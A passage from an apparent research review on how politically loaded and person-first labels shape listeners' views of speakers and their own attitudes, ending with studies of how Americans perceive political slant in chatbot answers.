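The two statements differed in more than the label. The careful senator introduced it with "I think the appropriate term for them is", while the blunt one said "I think we all know that I'm talking about". The first phrase draws attention to the effort of choosing a polite word, which could make a speaker seem anxious to please whatever word followed. Someone who says "undocumented immigrants" in passing might give that impression less strongly.

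Listeners' political views affected these reactions differently across experiments. In an earlier experiment that changed both the senator's opinions and the labels, conservatives accounted for most of the difference in authenticity and liberals for most of the difference in warmth. When mainly the labels changed, listeners' politics altered the effect on authenticity but did not detectably alter the effect on warmth.

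Another experiment, with 801 people, tested whether the reactions depend on sympathy for the group the label describes. The senator spoke about one of six groups. Liberals had more sympathy for three of them, including undocumented immigrants, and conservatives had more for the other three, including poor rural whites. The blunt labels included "illegals" and "white trash". The table shows how much the blunt labels changed the ratings, in standard deviations (Cohen's d).

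| | Conservative listeners | Liberal listeners |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Groups conservatives favour: loss of warmth | 0.82 | 0.40 |
| Groups conservatives favour: gain in authenticity | 0.10 | 0.62 |
| Groups liberals favour: loss of warmth | 1.03 | 0.82 |
| Groups liberals favour: gain in authenticity | 0.62 | 0.52 |

When the insult was to a group that conservatives like, conservatives mostly thought the senator cold, while liberals thought him authentic. This reverses the earlier pattern, so it counts against the idea that conservatives simply value plain speaking and liberals simply value kindness. But the reversal was only partial, because when the insult was to a group that liberals favour, both sides reacted in much the same way, and the original pattern appeared only among people at the ends of the political scale. Some of the labels were also gross insults, such as "misogynistic fascists"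 for opponents of abortion, and these are a poor guide to milder contrasts such as "illegal" and "undocumented".

This experiment also asked participants to predict the senator's positions on matters he hadn't mentioned. A blunt label made them think he was more likely to support the death penalty and less likely to support affirmative action, but it accounted for only about 1% and 3% of the remaining variation in those predictions, compared with 11% for predictions of how he would talk in future. Participants treated the label mainly as evidence of how the senator spoke and only slightly as evidence of his policies. The effects on policy predictions might be larger for a single label, since these figures average over insults to groups on both sides, whose effects could partly cancel out.

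### When listeners get the speaker wrong

Two further experiments suggest that people who use politically correct language are less easily influenced than they seem to others. Rosenblum and colleagues asked 59 people to write down their true opinions on five topics, once in a politically correct way and once in a politically incorrect way. The writers said they felt more authentic when writing the politically correct versions (5.54 against 4.53 out of 7). But when 358 other people read a selection of the statements, they judged the writers of the politically correct versions more easily influenced.

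In the other experiment, 486 pairs of strangers who disagreed about federal funding for historically black churches argued about it online. The researchers told one member of each pair to use either politically correct or politically incorrect language. People whose partners used politically correct language thought they had persuaded their partners more, but the partners reported about the same amount of persuasion either way. In both experiments, listeners interpreted tact as a sign of weakness, though self-reports are an imperfect check on either inference.

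Careful wording probably seems less authentic because it seems calculated. Readers rated the written statements on nine qualities, and only how strategic a statement seemed could account for the difference in authenticity. The paper's text describes the blunt statements as less strategic, but its printed averages for that item point the other way, presumably because the scoring was reversed. Blunt senators gained little from seeming more authentic. When readers were asked which of two senators should represent a position they shared, about 80% chose the politically correct one.

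Speakers often don't foresee that a politically correct term can make them seem less authentic. In a pilot study with 100 people, only 22% expected this effect, while 62% expected the term to make them seem warmer. A developer who chooses gentle wording to be kind could easily overlook that some users will find it evasive.

Harvard revoked the tenure of Francesca Gino, one of this paper's three authors, and ended her employment in May 2025 over allegations of research misconduct, according to GBH News' *In extremely rare move, Harvard revokes tenure and cuts ties* (2025). Her co-authors had already audited this paper. In a statement on Many Co-Authors' *Living #20*, they report that Gino neither collected nor analysed the data for any of the studies. They found and corrected two errors. Neither error changed which results were statistically significant.

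### Trust within and across parties

Partisan wording can also earn trust from people who share the speaker's politics. PsyPost summarises two experiments that Alexander Walker, Jonathan Fugelsang and Derek Koehler ran with 1,121 Democrats and Republicans. In the first, participants read a factual account of a political event and then an invented person's description of it. For one event, the liberal description was "expand voting rights", the conservative one was "reduce election security", and the neutral one was "expand mail-in voting".

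People rated speakers who used their own side's wording as more trustworthy, moral and open-minded, and were keener to talk politics with them. They thought worse of speakers who used the other side's wording. Across both parties combined, neutral descriptions got the most favorable responses.

These phrases also contain claims. "Reduce election security" is a claim about a law's effects, because a law could allow more voting by post without making elections less secure. Participants may therefore have trusted speakers for stating beliefs the participants already held, rather than for their choice of words. The neutral description avoided this problem by being more specific, but speakers choosing between two contested terms don't always have that option.

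The second experiment measured opinions about the events themselves. Partisan wording made people's views more extreme in the direction of their own party. Adding details to the brief description weakened this effect but did not remove it.

### "Latinx"

The fullest evidence about a single term concerns "Latinx", a gender-neutral alternative to "Latino" and "Latina". In a 2020 survey, 23% of Hispanic adults in the United States had heard of the word and only 3% used it for themselves. But according to CommonWealth Beacon's report on research by the political scientists Amanda Sahar d'Urso and Marcel Roman, the share of Democrats in Congress who had used it on social media rose from 10% in the 2015–16 session to half in 2019–20, while no Republican member used it.

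These figures make the word a very strong clue to party, but only when someone uses it. Every member of Congress who wrote "Latinx" was a Democrat. If the parties had equal numbers of members, a member who never wrote it would still have had a one in three chance of being a Democrat.

In several population surveys, d'Urso and Roman found that Latinos were less likely to support a politician who appealed to them as "Latinx". The backlash came from Latinos with negative attitudes towards LGBTQ people. D'Urso and Roman found no support for two other explanations that critics of the word had offered. Some critics said it disrespects Spanish, in which nouns don't end in "nx". Ruben Gallego, a Democratic congressman from Arizona who banned it from his office's communications, said that people used it to appease rich white progressives.

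They call this identity-expansion backlash. The new label widens the group to include people whom some existing members would rather exclude, and those members turn against whoever uses it. On this account, listeners correctly inferred that the speaker wanted to include gender minorities, and some disliked the speaker for it. Roman welcomes the word because it includes gender minorities, though he thinks Democrats were wise to drop it.

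Explaining a term should not help much if people object to what it means. In an August 2022 survey of 1,333 Americans, a random half first read a sentence saying that "Latinx" is not gender specific. Support was 19.4% without the explanation and 23.8% with it, but opposition rose from 19.4% to 33%. Many people who would otherwise have been undecided opposed the word once they knew its purpose.

The same survey gives reason to doubt that the term loses Democrats much support. Opponents of "Latinx" had about 40% lower odds of approving of President Biden, even after the researchers controlled for party and other characteristics. But among Democrats, Hispanic people and black people, opposition to the word had no detectable association with approval. Most of the term's strongest opponents were unlikely to vote Democratic anyway.

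D'Urso and Roman studied voting patterns and reached a different conclusion. Hispanic voters with negative views of LGBTQ people moved further towards Donald Trump between 2016 and 2020 if they lived in areas where more people searched for "Latinx" online. This is suggestive, but those areas may also have had fiercer arguments about gender and sexuality, which could have moved voters without the word. Given its size, the 2022 national survey probably included only two or three hundred Hispanic people, too few to rule out a modest loss of support. It also asked about Biden, who had largely stopped using the term by then. The evidence that "Latinx" makes some listeners like a politician less is therefore stronger than the evidence that it decided many votes.

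Three other experiments, with 1,204 Latino adults, suggest that the term "Latinx" brings inclusion to mind even for people who don't object to it. Participants described what made them distinctive, either as individuals or as "Latinx", "Latino" or "Hispanic" people. Those who were asked to think of themselves as "Latinx" expressed more support for pro-LGBTQ policies afterwards.

### Terms that voters don't use

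In the memo *Was It Something I Said?* (2025), the centrist think tank Third Way urges Democrats to avoid more than forty terms, including "Latinx". The memo groups most of the terms by the communities they come from, with "holding space" under therapy, "systems of oppression" under the seminar room and "the unhoused" under organisers' jargon.

For each group, the memo states what voters supposedly hear, such as "I'm smarter and more concerned about important issues than you" in the case of seminar-room language. The complaint is mostly about speakers' condescension toward listeners and less about the policies they support. Third Way also argues that unfamiliar phrases sound like a cover for extreme intentions. Rosenblum and colleagues similarly found that careful labels seem strategic, but their experiments compared polite terms with rude ones, not jargon with plain English.

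The memo's evidence comes from focus groups. Third Way reports that in many hours of discussion, no voter volunteered any of the terms except to mock Democrats. That shows that the terms are rare in ordinary speech and that some people ridicule them, but not what most listeners infer about a speaker who uses one. People rarely volunteer "myocardial infarction" either, for example, but few think a cardiologist is arrogant for saying it.

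In *Political language panics are a distraction … or worse*, Topaz and Higdon reply that vocabulary did not lose Democrats the 2024 election. They cite exit polls from Pennsylvania in which 43% to 50% of Trump's voters named the economy as their main concern and 21% to 26% named immigration. This is weak evidence, because voters asked for their most important issue are unlikely to name vocabulary even if it affected their vote. If a candidate's wording made her seem out of touch, some voters might have trusted her less on the economy and still answered "the economy".

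Their other argument is stronger. Research on campaigns finds that contact with voters and advertising close to an election have almost no effect on how people vote. If whole campaigns change so few votes, a few phrases probably change even fewer. Years of hearing a party talk a certain way could matter more than one campaign, though. The memo's claim about elections is therefore doubtful, but its claim about condescension could still be right, since people can find a speaker irritating and vote for her anyway. Irritation matters more for a chatbot, because users who dislike its tone can stop using it.

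### From politicians to chatbots

Politicians have a motive for choosing their words carefully, which might make listeners unusually suspicious of them. Rosenblum and colleagues checked this in a supplementary experiment with 401 people, who read a statement by either a politician or an acquaintance. The wording affected impressions of the two in much the same way, so the reactions are not limited to politicians. But an acquaintance also has friends, a background and probably a vote, so the experiment doesn't show whether people would react the same way to a language model.

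A survey is a closer parallel to a chatbot, because people expect whoever writes the questions to be impartial. In *Gender-Inclusive and Technical Vs. Colloquial Wording Effects on Web-Based Surveys*, Turner, Jozkowski and colleagues (2026) varied the wording of questions about abortion for a national sample of 1,598 people. Gender-inclusive language (presumably phrases such as "pregnant people") affected the attitudes that some groups expressed, including Republicans who support abortion rights and Republicans who oppose them. The researchers connect this with how impartial the questioners seem, but their conference abstract doesn't give the direction or size of any effect. The finding is a reason to suspect that word choice can make a supposedly neutral speaker stop seeming neutral, but it doesn't show how often this happens.

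The experiments on politicians may also exaggerate how political the inference is. Sloman and colleagues asked people to choose between two parties, so every answer was political. Someone who sees "undocumented" in a chatbot's answer could instead attribute it to a cautious legal department or to wording learned from news reports, and a study that offered only "left" and "right" as answers would miss these explanations.

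Findings about authenticity are harder to apply to chatbots. A careful label would not be good evidence that a chatbot gives in easily, because one that says "illegal immigrants" may give in just as easily. Users who drew that conclusion would still often be correct, since models do shift towards the politics a user declares.

Participants in most of these experiments also judged a stranger on one short statement. Walker points out that knowing a speaker's politics might change how much partisan wording persuades people. Chatbot users often already have an opinion of the company and may have read hundreds of the chatbot's answers. A single term could matter less to them because they have so much other evidence, or more if they see it in every answer and decide that the company has a policy.

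Partisan wording is attractive to politicians because they can succeed by pleasing one side. A chatbot that gives everyone the same answer has more reason to use neutral descriptions, which earned the most trust across party lines in Walker's first experiment. A chatbot that mirrors each user's labels could earn trust from both sides without neutral descriptions.

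## Experiments on how a term changes readers' own attitudes and words

A chatbot's wording may affect a user's own attitudes and vocabulary, as well as their opinion of the chatbot. Someone who keeps reading "undocumented immigrants" could start to think differently about immigration, or could start saying "undocumented" without changing their opinion. A change in a reader's own attitude caused by a text's wording is called a framing effect.

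### Swapping a label and changing the argument

Political scientists distinguish equivalency frames from issue frames. An equivalency frame replaces one phrase with another that is logically the same. In an example by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, a disease threatens 600 people. Participants tend to prefer a treatment that will certainly save 200 people to a gamble, but they tend to prefer the gamble when the same treatment is described as one in which 400 people will certainly die. An issue frame draws attention to a different consideration. For example, people are more willing to let the Ku Klux Klan hold a rally when a question presents the rally as a matter of free speech rather than public safety.

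When a reader changes her mind in the disease example, the change looks like an error because she has learned nothing new, but a reader who supports the rally after thinking about free speech may have noticed a good reason to do so. People who worry that a chatbot's labels will sway its users usually assume that labels work as in the disease example, changing opinions without any reason for the change.

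Merolla, Ramakrishnan and Haynes (2013), in *"Illegal," "Undocumented," or "Unauthorized"*, tested both kinds of frame in a 2007 survey of 2,188 Americans. They asked about legal status for immigrants who lacked it, automatic citizenship for their U.S.-born children, and the DREAM Act, a proposal to let immigrants who had finished an American high school earn legal status through college or the military. Each question used a term chosen at random to describe the immigrants, either "illegal", "undocumented" or "unauthorized".

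The label made no detectable difference to average support for any of the three policies, but other changes of a few words did. Answers ran from −2 (strongly against the more generous policy) to 2 (strongly for it). Replacing "amnesty" with an "opportunity to eventually become legal citizens" raised average support by about 0.7 points, or 17% of the scale. Adding that the immigrants had come to the country as young children raised average support for the DREAM Act from 0.07 to 0.41.

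"Amnesty" suggests forgiving an offence, while an "opportunity" suggests that people will still have to meet some conditions. Someone who arrived as a small child did not choose to break the law. The phrases therefore gave participants reasons to answer differently.

### A news agency drops "illegal immigrant"

In April 2013 the Associated Press (AP), a news agency, told its journalists to stop calling people "illegal immigrants". Many American newspapers and broadcasters reprint AP reports with few or no changes, so the ban soon affected their wording too. Djourelova (2023), in *Persuasion through Slanted Language*, treated the ban as a natural experiment, an event that happens to divide people into groups much as a researcher would. Newspapers relied heavily on the AP in some counties and hardly used it in others. If the term affects opinion, views on immigration should have softened more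 in the counties that relied on the AP.

Support for increasing border security fell slightly, by 0.8 percentage points for each standard deviation of extra reliance on the AP, according to the American Economic Association's research summary *The power of word choice* (2023). That is about 2% of the gap between Republicans and Democrats. Support fell similarly for fining firms that employ unauthorised immigrants and for letting the police question people they suspect of being in the country illegally.

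Several checks in Djourelova's (2023) *Online Appendix* suggest that the ban caused the change. Before 2013, views in counties that relied on the AP had not been diverging from views in other counties. The gap in support for border security became clear in 2014 and was still there in 2017. Opinions on nine other subjects, including abortion and gay marriage, did not shift. Immigration views also did not shift in places that relied on Reuters, which had not yet changed its terms.

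In other results in the appendix, support for giving immigrants legal status did not change detectably in any year, and neither did votes for Republican candidates. Once Djourelova controlled for county and year, a local newspaper's use of "illegal immigrant" no longer predicted its readers' views, but the changes in use that she could trace to the ban did. Counts of one phrase in one newspaper are noisy, which could hide a small effect, but the mismatch is a reason not to rely heavily on the exact figure.

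After the ban, the AP's journalists mostly left out any direct reference to legal status instead of replacing "illegal immigrant" with another label. The amount and general tone of immigration coverage stayed the same, but readers learned less often that the people in a story lacked permission to be in the country. That omission could soften opinions even if "illegal" and "undocumented" had identical effects.

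### Experiments that change only the label

Djourelova's appendix also collects survey experiments on immigration terms. To compare them, she estimates a persuasion rate. If M is the share of people who take the restrictive view after reading the milder wording, and H is the share who take it after the harsher one, the rate is

(H − M) / (1 − M)

Suppose that 40% of people take the restrictive view after reading "undocumented" and 48% after reading "illegal". The rate is then 0.08 / 0.60, or 13%, meaning that 13% of the people who would not otherwise have held the view adopt it after reading the harsher label. The rates are rough because Djourelova calculates them by converting average ratings into shares of people. The table shows the main comparisons.

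| Milder wording | Harsher wording | Change in restrictive or hostile views with the milder wording | Persuasion rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "undocumented" | "illegal" | None detected in two experiments, −8.1% and −9.1% in two others | 14.6% and 13.9% in the latter two |
| "undocumented workers" | "illegal aliens" | −10.6% | 11.5% |
| "Latino immigrants" | "undocumented Latino immigrants" | −6.3% | 13.6% |
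| "immigrants" | "illegal immigrants" | −29.1% | 43.5% |
| "opportunity to become citizen" | "amnesty" | −17.8% | 50.8% |

The largest effects come from wordings that change the meaning of the text. "Immigrants" includes people with visas and green cards, so warmer answers about them are to be expected. The AP's reports moved towards this kind of wording, but the change had little effect on opinion, probably because AP reports are only a fraction of what people read about immigration.

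The experiments that swapped "illegal" for "undocumented" had conflicting results, possibly because they measured different things. The two that found no effect, by Merolla and colleagues and by a team that surveyed voters in Iowa, measured opinions about policies. Those that found an effect mostly measured prejudice or how people evaluate immigrants. A harsher label may make people feel colder towards a group without changing what they want the government to do.

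Experiments on labels for other groups found similarly weak effects. In Jones's *Language and LGBTQ politics*, 904 registered voters in one American state answered questions about "LGB", "LGBT" or "LGBTQ" people. On a scale from 0 to 1, support for requiring businesses to serve them was 0.66, 0.71 and 0.66 respectively. None of the differences was statistically significant, and the label didn't matter to liberals or conservatives separately. The three terms cover different sets of people, which could have explained an effect if there had been one. Jones also reviews studies comparing "homosexual" with "gay". One poll found a ten-point difference on military service, but other studies found almost none, and a result about authoritarian personalities failed to replicate.

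### Do people answer the question or the pollster?

Reading "illegal" may change a person's answer without changing her opinion. *What do Americans think about immigrants?* (Rossell Hayes, 2025) describes an attempt by the polling company YouGov to separate the two effects. Around the start of 2024, YouGov split 3,000 American adults into groups and asked some of them directly for their opinion of "immigrants", "illegal immigrants" or "undocumented immigrants".

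About the same share of people were unfavourable to "illegal immigrants" (38%) as to "undocumented immigrants" (39%). But fewer were favourable to "undocumented immigrants" (13%) than to "illegal immigrants" (20%), the opposite of what advocates of the newer term would expect.

Other participants took part in a list experiment, which hides each person's opinion of any one group. They read the names of six groups and said only how many they viewed favourably. Five groups, including atheists and moderates, were the same for everyone. YouGov randomly assigned the sixth from the three immigrant groups, so any difference between the average counts must come from that group or from chance. The average count was 2.27 with "undocumented immigrants" on the list and 2.25 with "illegal immigrants". This implies a gap of two percentage points in favourable views, too small to distinguish from zero.

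Rossell Hayes suggests that people felt pressure to answer a certain way when the question named the group directly. Sympathetic people who consider "illegal immigrants" a slur might give a warmer answer to push back against it. They would be responding to the pollster's apparent politics, which is speaker inference, without changing their own attitude. Merolla and colleagues found something similar among first-generation immigrants, who were about ten percentage points more likely to strongly support the DREAM Act when the question said "illegal" than when it said "undocumented". But this was one of many subgroups they checked.

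The list experiment could easily miss a real gap of several points, because opinions of five other groups add noise to every answer. The seven-point gap in the direct answers could also be largely due to chance, since the margin of error is about 6.5 points. The two methods also seem to measure different things. The lists imply that 26 percentage points more Americans like immigrants than like undocumented immigrants, yet only 20% said they liked immigrants when YouGov asked directly. The direct question allowed a neutral answer, which many people chose, but the list did not. This survey doesn't establish that people react to loaded wording without changing their views, though the idea is plausible.

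### Clinical and person-first terms

Audits of chatbots count "substance abuser" as a stigmatising term partly because of an experiment by John Kelly and Cassandra Westerhoff (2010). They gave 516 clinicians at two mental health conferences a short description of a man in treatment, identical except that it called him either "a substance abuser" or a person with "a substance use disorder". According to Zwick, Appleseth and Arndt (2020) in *Stigma*, clinicians who read "substance abuser" made more punitive judgements and were more inclined to see the drug use as wilful misconduct. The label made no detectable difference on other questions, including how threatening the man seemed.

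The effect was modest but worrying, because the participants were professionals who presumably knew that both terms described the same patients. *The value of person-first language in forensic mental health services* (2026) describes the effects in this experiment and a related one as small to medium.

However, the new phrase both mentions the person first and replaces "abuse" with "disorder". Zwick and colleagues point out that "abuse" falls between "homicide" and "rape" in ratings of how pleasant English words are. Dropping that word may account for most of the benefit. If so, "person who abuses substances" would do little good, even though it puts the person first.

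Schumann and Zohny (2024) reviewed the evidence in *Does attitude importance moderate the effects of person-first language?*, a registered report, which means that a journal assessed the study's plan before the researchers collected any data. The table gives the benefits they list, in standard deviations.

| Replaced label | What improved | Size of the benefit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "addicts" | Sympathy and willingness to help | 0.61 |
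| "substance abuser" | Automatic associations | 0.39 |
| "violent offenders" | Belief that they will reoffend | 0.21 |
| Labels for people who committed property or drug offences | Nothing detected | None |

They also describe a study by St. Louis of twelve pairs of terms. Person-first wording improved impressions in only two pairs, where "person with leprosy" replaced "leper" and "person with psychosis" replaced "psychotic". Both original terms are common insults. When the original term is more neutral, person-first wording may have little to improve.

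Schumann and Zohny reported the results of their own experiment in October 2025. They recruited 681 British residents, who rated "violent criminals", "people who have committed a violent crime", "the physically disabled", "people with a physical disability" or "most people". They expected person-first wording to improve ratings of both groups, but more so for disabled people because opinions about crime are harder to shift.

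Schumann and Zohny (2025) found almost the opposite. Person-first wording for people who had committed violent crimes reduced participants' negative stereotypes of them from 3.88 to 3.49 on a five-point scale, and negative feelings from 4.25 to 3.86. Participants were also more willing to work with or live near them. The new wording closed about a quarter of the gap in negative stereotypes between this group and "most people", and about a sixth of the gap in negative feelings.

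The wording had no detectable effect on negative stereotypes of disabled people, negative feelings towards them or willingness to approach them. It lowered positive stereotypes from 3.79 to 3.49, perhaps because the careful phrasing reminded participants that other people stigmatise the group. Dehumanisation rose slightly, but the difference did not meet the stricter threshold the researchers had set because they were testing five outcomes. Opinions of disabled people were already very favourable, so there was little room for improvement.

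Person-first language did not detectably reduce dehumanisation of people who had committed violent crimes. It should have done so if it helps, as advocates say, by reminding readers that they are reading about a person. An alternative explanation is that the two phrases suggest different people. "Violent criminals" sounds like people who make a habit of violence, while "people who have committed a violent crime" includes someone who hit a stranger once, twenty years ago. The researchers gave both groups the same definition, which should have reduced this difference but may not have removed it. *Changing Language May Not Be Enough to Change Public Perceptions of Individuals* describes a study in which students likewise judged a mental illness more permanent when a sentence used a noun for the person than when it said the person had the illness.

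Of the 136 participants who had rated "people who have committed a violent crime", 47 said a few minutes later that the survey had used the term "violent criminals". Schumann and Zohny excluded these participants, as planned. Nobody in the "violent criminals" group made the opposite mistake, so the exclusions changed the person-first group far more than the other. The people left in the person-first group may have been more attentive or more sympathetic to begin with. This is less of a concern because the results were largely the same when Schumann and Zohny put most of the excluded participants back.

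The benefit of person-first language therefore appears small to moderate where the old label is harsh, and unreliable elsewhere. *Person-First or Identity-First* (2026), a study of 238 young adults, found that the choice of form did not affect how central they thought a disability was to someone's identity. Most of these experiments record what people say about strangers straight after reading a phrase. They are decent evidence for avoiding "substance abuser", which has no downside for a chatbot, but weak evidence that rewording every label would change how anyone treats disabled people or patients.

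### Morning-after pills and "pre-born infants"

Before Ohio voted on abortion rights in 2023, campaigners on each side fought over whether the official text should say "fetus" or "unborn child". Hansen (2025), in *Wording Matters*, tested several such choices in a preregistered experiment, one whose plan he had published in advance. In April 2024, 777 Americans rated their support for four statements about the first three months of pregnancy, from 0 to 10. About half read wording typical of abortion-rights groups, and the rest read wording typical of their opponents.

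| Women should have access to, or the right to | Average support | Opponents' wording | Average support |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "the morning after pill as emergency contraception" | 8.34 | "potentially abortion causing emergency contraception" | 7.75 |
| "physician prescribed medication" to end a pregnancy | 7.61 | "chemical abortions" | 7.10 |
| "abortion procedures" | 7.58 | "surgical abortion" | 7.43 |
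| "abort an embryo" | 7.52 | "abort a pre-born infant" | 7.00 |

The differences in the first, second and fourth rows, which range from 0.15 to 0.21 standard deviations, are statistically significant, though the second and fourth only just. Average support stayed at 7 or above with every wording, so the terms weakened support without turning it into opposition.

The largest difference came from a phrase that makes a false factual claim, that emergency contraception causes abortions. Hansen told participants afterwards that some of the statements had been misleading. "Physician prescribed" also adds information, since it implies medical supervision. "Embryo" and "pre-born infant" come closest to being two labels for the same thing, although much of the disagreement between the two sides is about whether an embryo counts as an infant. Each participant also read all of one side's statements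 in the same order, so later answers may reflect the combined effect of the earlier wording. An earlier study by Singer and Couper, which swapped only "baby" and "fetus", found no significant effect on support for abortion.

### Picking up a chatbot's words

People can pick up a term without being persuaded by it. In *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication*, Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues (2024) looked for words that ChatGPT uses unusually often in speech, where people can't paste in its answers. The 2026 version covers 824,634 podcast episodes, about 737,000 hours of audio. A classifier trained on hesitations, repetitions and similar signs had already screened out scripted talk.

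The researchers had GPT models edit human-written text and scored each word by how much more common it became. "Delve" came at or near the top. They then estimated how often podcasters would have said "delve" if ChatGPT had never appeared, using a synthetic control. This was a weighted blend of words that ChatGPT uses about as often as people do and whose use had closely followed that of "delve" before November 2022. If the use of "delve" then diverged from that of the blend, something specific to "delve" had changed.

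Between 13 and 18 months after ChatGPT's release, people on science and technology podcasts used "delve" about 44% more than predicted. The increase was about 30% on education and business podcasts. In a general sample of podcasts, the increase was 9%, too small a difference to be sure of. Of the 36 words most typical of ChatGPT, 28 became more common in speech. When the researchers repeated the analysis with 28 earlier dates in place of ChatGPT's release, they found no such rise.

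Use of "delve" then fell, and by the last months of the data it was 15% below the predicted level on science podcasts and 35% below it in the general sample. Newer models had largely stopped using the word, and the press had made it famous as a sign of AI writing. Yakura and colleagues think that speakers began to avoid it because they didn't want to sound like a chatbot. Other words that models favoured but that attracted less attention, such as "meticulous" and "boast", stayed common. If this explanation is right, "delve" acquired a social meaning within about two years, much as "illegal alien" did over decades.

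Podcasts can't show where a speaker picked up a word, so the researchers also ran a preregistered experiment with 496 people. Participants played a game in which they identified pictures from a chatbot's descriptions. The researchers had secretly told the chatbot to prefer one of two synonyms, such as "mug" over "cup". Participants then described the pictures aloud, and used the chatbot's word 61% of the time and the alternative 17% of the time. After three minutes of unrelated puzzles, they described new pictures for an imaginary human partner, and still used the chatbot's word 58% of the time and the alternative 23% of the time. Only 15 participants noticed anything about the chatbot's vocabulary.

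This is strong evidence that people copy a chatbot's words without meaning to, at least for a few minutes. The effect is about as large as the one between two people in conversation, so a chatbot has more influence than a person only because it talks to more people. The experiment lasted only one session, so we don't know whether anyone was still saying "mug" the next day.

Adopting a word is also different from adopting a view. Choosing a name for a mug or using the word "delve" doesn't express an opinion. Yakura and colleagues ask whether chatbots might pass on ways of thinking as they pass on words, but did not test this. A test would have a chatbot say "undocumented" to some people and "illegal" to others, then record the labels they use afterwards and their opinions on deportation. The survey experiments suggest that the labels would change much more than the opinions.

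Copying could still cause misunderstandings. A conservative who picks up "undocumented" from a chatbot may seem to friends to have new political sympathies. If enough people pick up the term this way, it will become a less reliable sign of a speaker's politics.

### When wording matters most

Merolla and colleagues explain their results by what people already knew. Few Americans knew the details of immigration bills, so they relied heavily on phrases such as "amnesty" to judge them. But most already had a picture of an immigrant without legal status, and all three labels brought that picture to mind. The effects of the AP's ban fit this explanation, since opinions moved most among moderates and in places with few immigrants, where people depended more on the news. "Amnesty" also had no detectable effect on first-generation immigrants, who probably knew more about the subject, though the survey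 included few of them.

Hansen's wordings mattered even though Americans have argued about abortion for decades. But people can have firm views on abortion and know little about how particular drugs work, and the wording mattered most for the morning-after pill. Information seems to reduce the effect of wording in other cases too. In the experiments on partisan wording and trust, adding details to a slanted description weakened its effect on opinions.

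Repetition probably matters as well. In most experiments, people see a term once or a few times, whereas the effect of the AP's ban took more than a year to become clear. Someone who uses the same chatbot every day may read one of its usual terms thousands of times.

A chatbot's answer is usually long enough to explain its terms, so replacing "illegal" with "undocumented" in a full account of border policy should change few readers' views. A term is more likely to change readers' attitudes when the answer leaves out a relevant fact, as the AP's reports often did, or when the term contains a claim that the reader can't check. If a chatbot calls the morning-after pill "abortion-causing", a user who has never heard of the pill may mistake that false claim for a plain description.

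## User ratings of political slant in chatbot answers

Few of the experiments on listeners and readers used chatbot answers. In the largest study that did, the political scientists Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall asked Americans to judge the politics of answers from 24 language models. They measured perceived slant, the political lean that people report seeing in a text, rather than a lean that a program computes.

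Researchers asked models from eight companies 30 political questions, on topics including school vouchers, transgender rights and the death penalty (Harrison, *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics*, 2025). The 10,007 participants saw answers side by side, without the models' names, and judged which way they leaned politically. They made 180,126 judgements, or 18 each (Polarization Research Lab, *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs*, 2025).

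A model's score is the average rating of its answers. An average near zero could mean that most people saw no slant, or that Republicans saw a lean to the left and Democrats an equal lean to the right. The study also reports each party's ratings separately, which helps distinguish between these cases.

On 18 of the 30 questions, participants saw nearly all the models' answers as left-leaning. Republicans saw a left slant in all eight companies' models, and Democrats saw a milder one in seven companies' models. OpenAI's models had the strongest perceived slant, four times that of Google's. Second were the models from xAI, whose owner Elon Musk promotes its Grok chatbot as "anti-woke". The average ratings for Google's and DeepSeek's models did not differ significantly from neutral.

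In *AI's Political Architecture*, Hall reports a later round of ratings that covered models released by late summer 2025. By then, Grok had the strongest left slant of the five models he shows, and only Gemini scored close to neutral. Democrats still saw a left slant in three of the five.

The researchers also told models to take a neutral stance. Participants, particularly Republicans, then saw less slant, and they rated the answers as better. Republicans also became modestly more interested in using the models.

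In Hall's later results, Democrats, Republicans and independents all gave their highest quality ratings to answers that seemed unslanted to them. People may call an answer neutral because they like it, so this doesn't prove that they want neutrality. The experiment with the neutral instruction is better evidence because the researchers changed the answers.

### Slant in plain English

The study doesn't isolate the effect of vocabulary. The researchers told every model to write at a ninth-grade level, suitable for readers of about fourteen, which made specialist terms such as "discourses" or "alcohol use disorder" unlikely. Participants still saw a slant in the answers.

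Harrison quotes an answer in which a model from the Chinese company Alibaba recommended abolishing the death penalty because abolition "promotes fairness and shows that human life is always valuable". The quoted words contain no jargon, but the answer took a side and did not mention victims' families or the possibility that executions deter murder. Participants saw it as left-leaning, and probably would have whatever words it used.

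The instruction to be neutral changed both the content and the wording of the answers. A Google model's neutral answer gave strong arguments for both sides and concluded that the states remain divided. The neutral answers were also more likely to contain words such as "balance", "complex" and "careful consideration". Any of these changes could have reduced the perceived slant. The words may have had no effect of their own, because an answer that presents two sides needs words like "sides".

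Hedging words such as "complex" and "multifaceted" don't suit every question. A hedge sounds fair on the death penalty because many Americans accept that there are two respectable positions. But Gemini infuriated people when it used "multifaceted" in response to a question about whether paedophilia is wrong.

*Can AI Debias the News?* (Feroz and Kunst, 2026) came closer to separating words from arguments, though it used news headlines instead of chatbot answers. Feroz and Kunst had a language model replace emotive words with milder ones in ten opinion headlines from MSNBC, a left-leaning American broadcaster. For example, "Trump's new attack on the Civil Rights Act" became "Trump's new criticism". Then 176 Republicans each read all ten headlines, some in the original wording and some in the milder wording.

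The milder words made no detectable difference to how biased, trustworthy or complete the headlines seemed. Perceived bias against conservatives fell by 0.09 points on a seven-point scale (95% confidence interval from a fall of 0.22 to a rise of 0.04). But when 100 other conservatives saw both versions side by side, they rated the milder one as less biased, at 59.4 out of 100 compared with 63.1.

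These two results are compatible, because a fall of 0.22 points on the first scale is about the same as a fall of 3.7 points on the second. The effect of the words was small in both cases, and easier to detect when readers could compare the versions. The participants in Westwood's study also compared answers, so they may have noticed differences that somebody reading a single answer would miss.

In a second experiment, Feroz and Kunst let the model rephrase the headlines more thoroughly. Conservatives found the rephrased headlines more trustworthy and were more willing to engage with them, and liberals did not react against the changes. One sample rewrite the researchers gave the model turned "None of us are safe from a lawless White House" into "Concerns grow over unlawful actions by the current White House". This changed the headline's claim as well as its tone, from asserting a danger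 to reporting that people are worried.

### Bots with a built-in lean

He, Horne and Nevo reported in *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information...* (July 2026) that most participants recognised a chatbot's political lean. They built two fact-checking bots on GPT-5.1, one left-leaning and one right-leaning, which 705 Americans used to check political headlines in two experiments.

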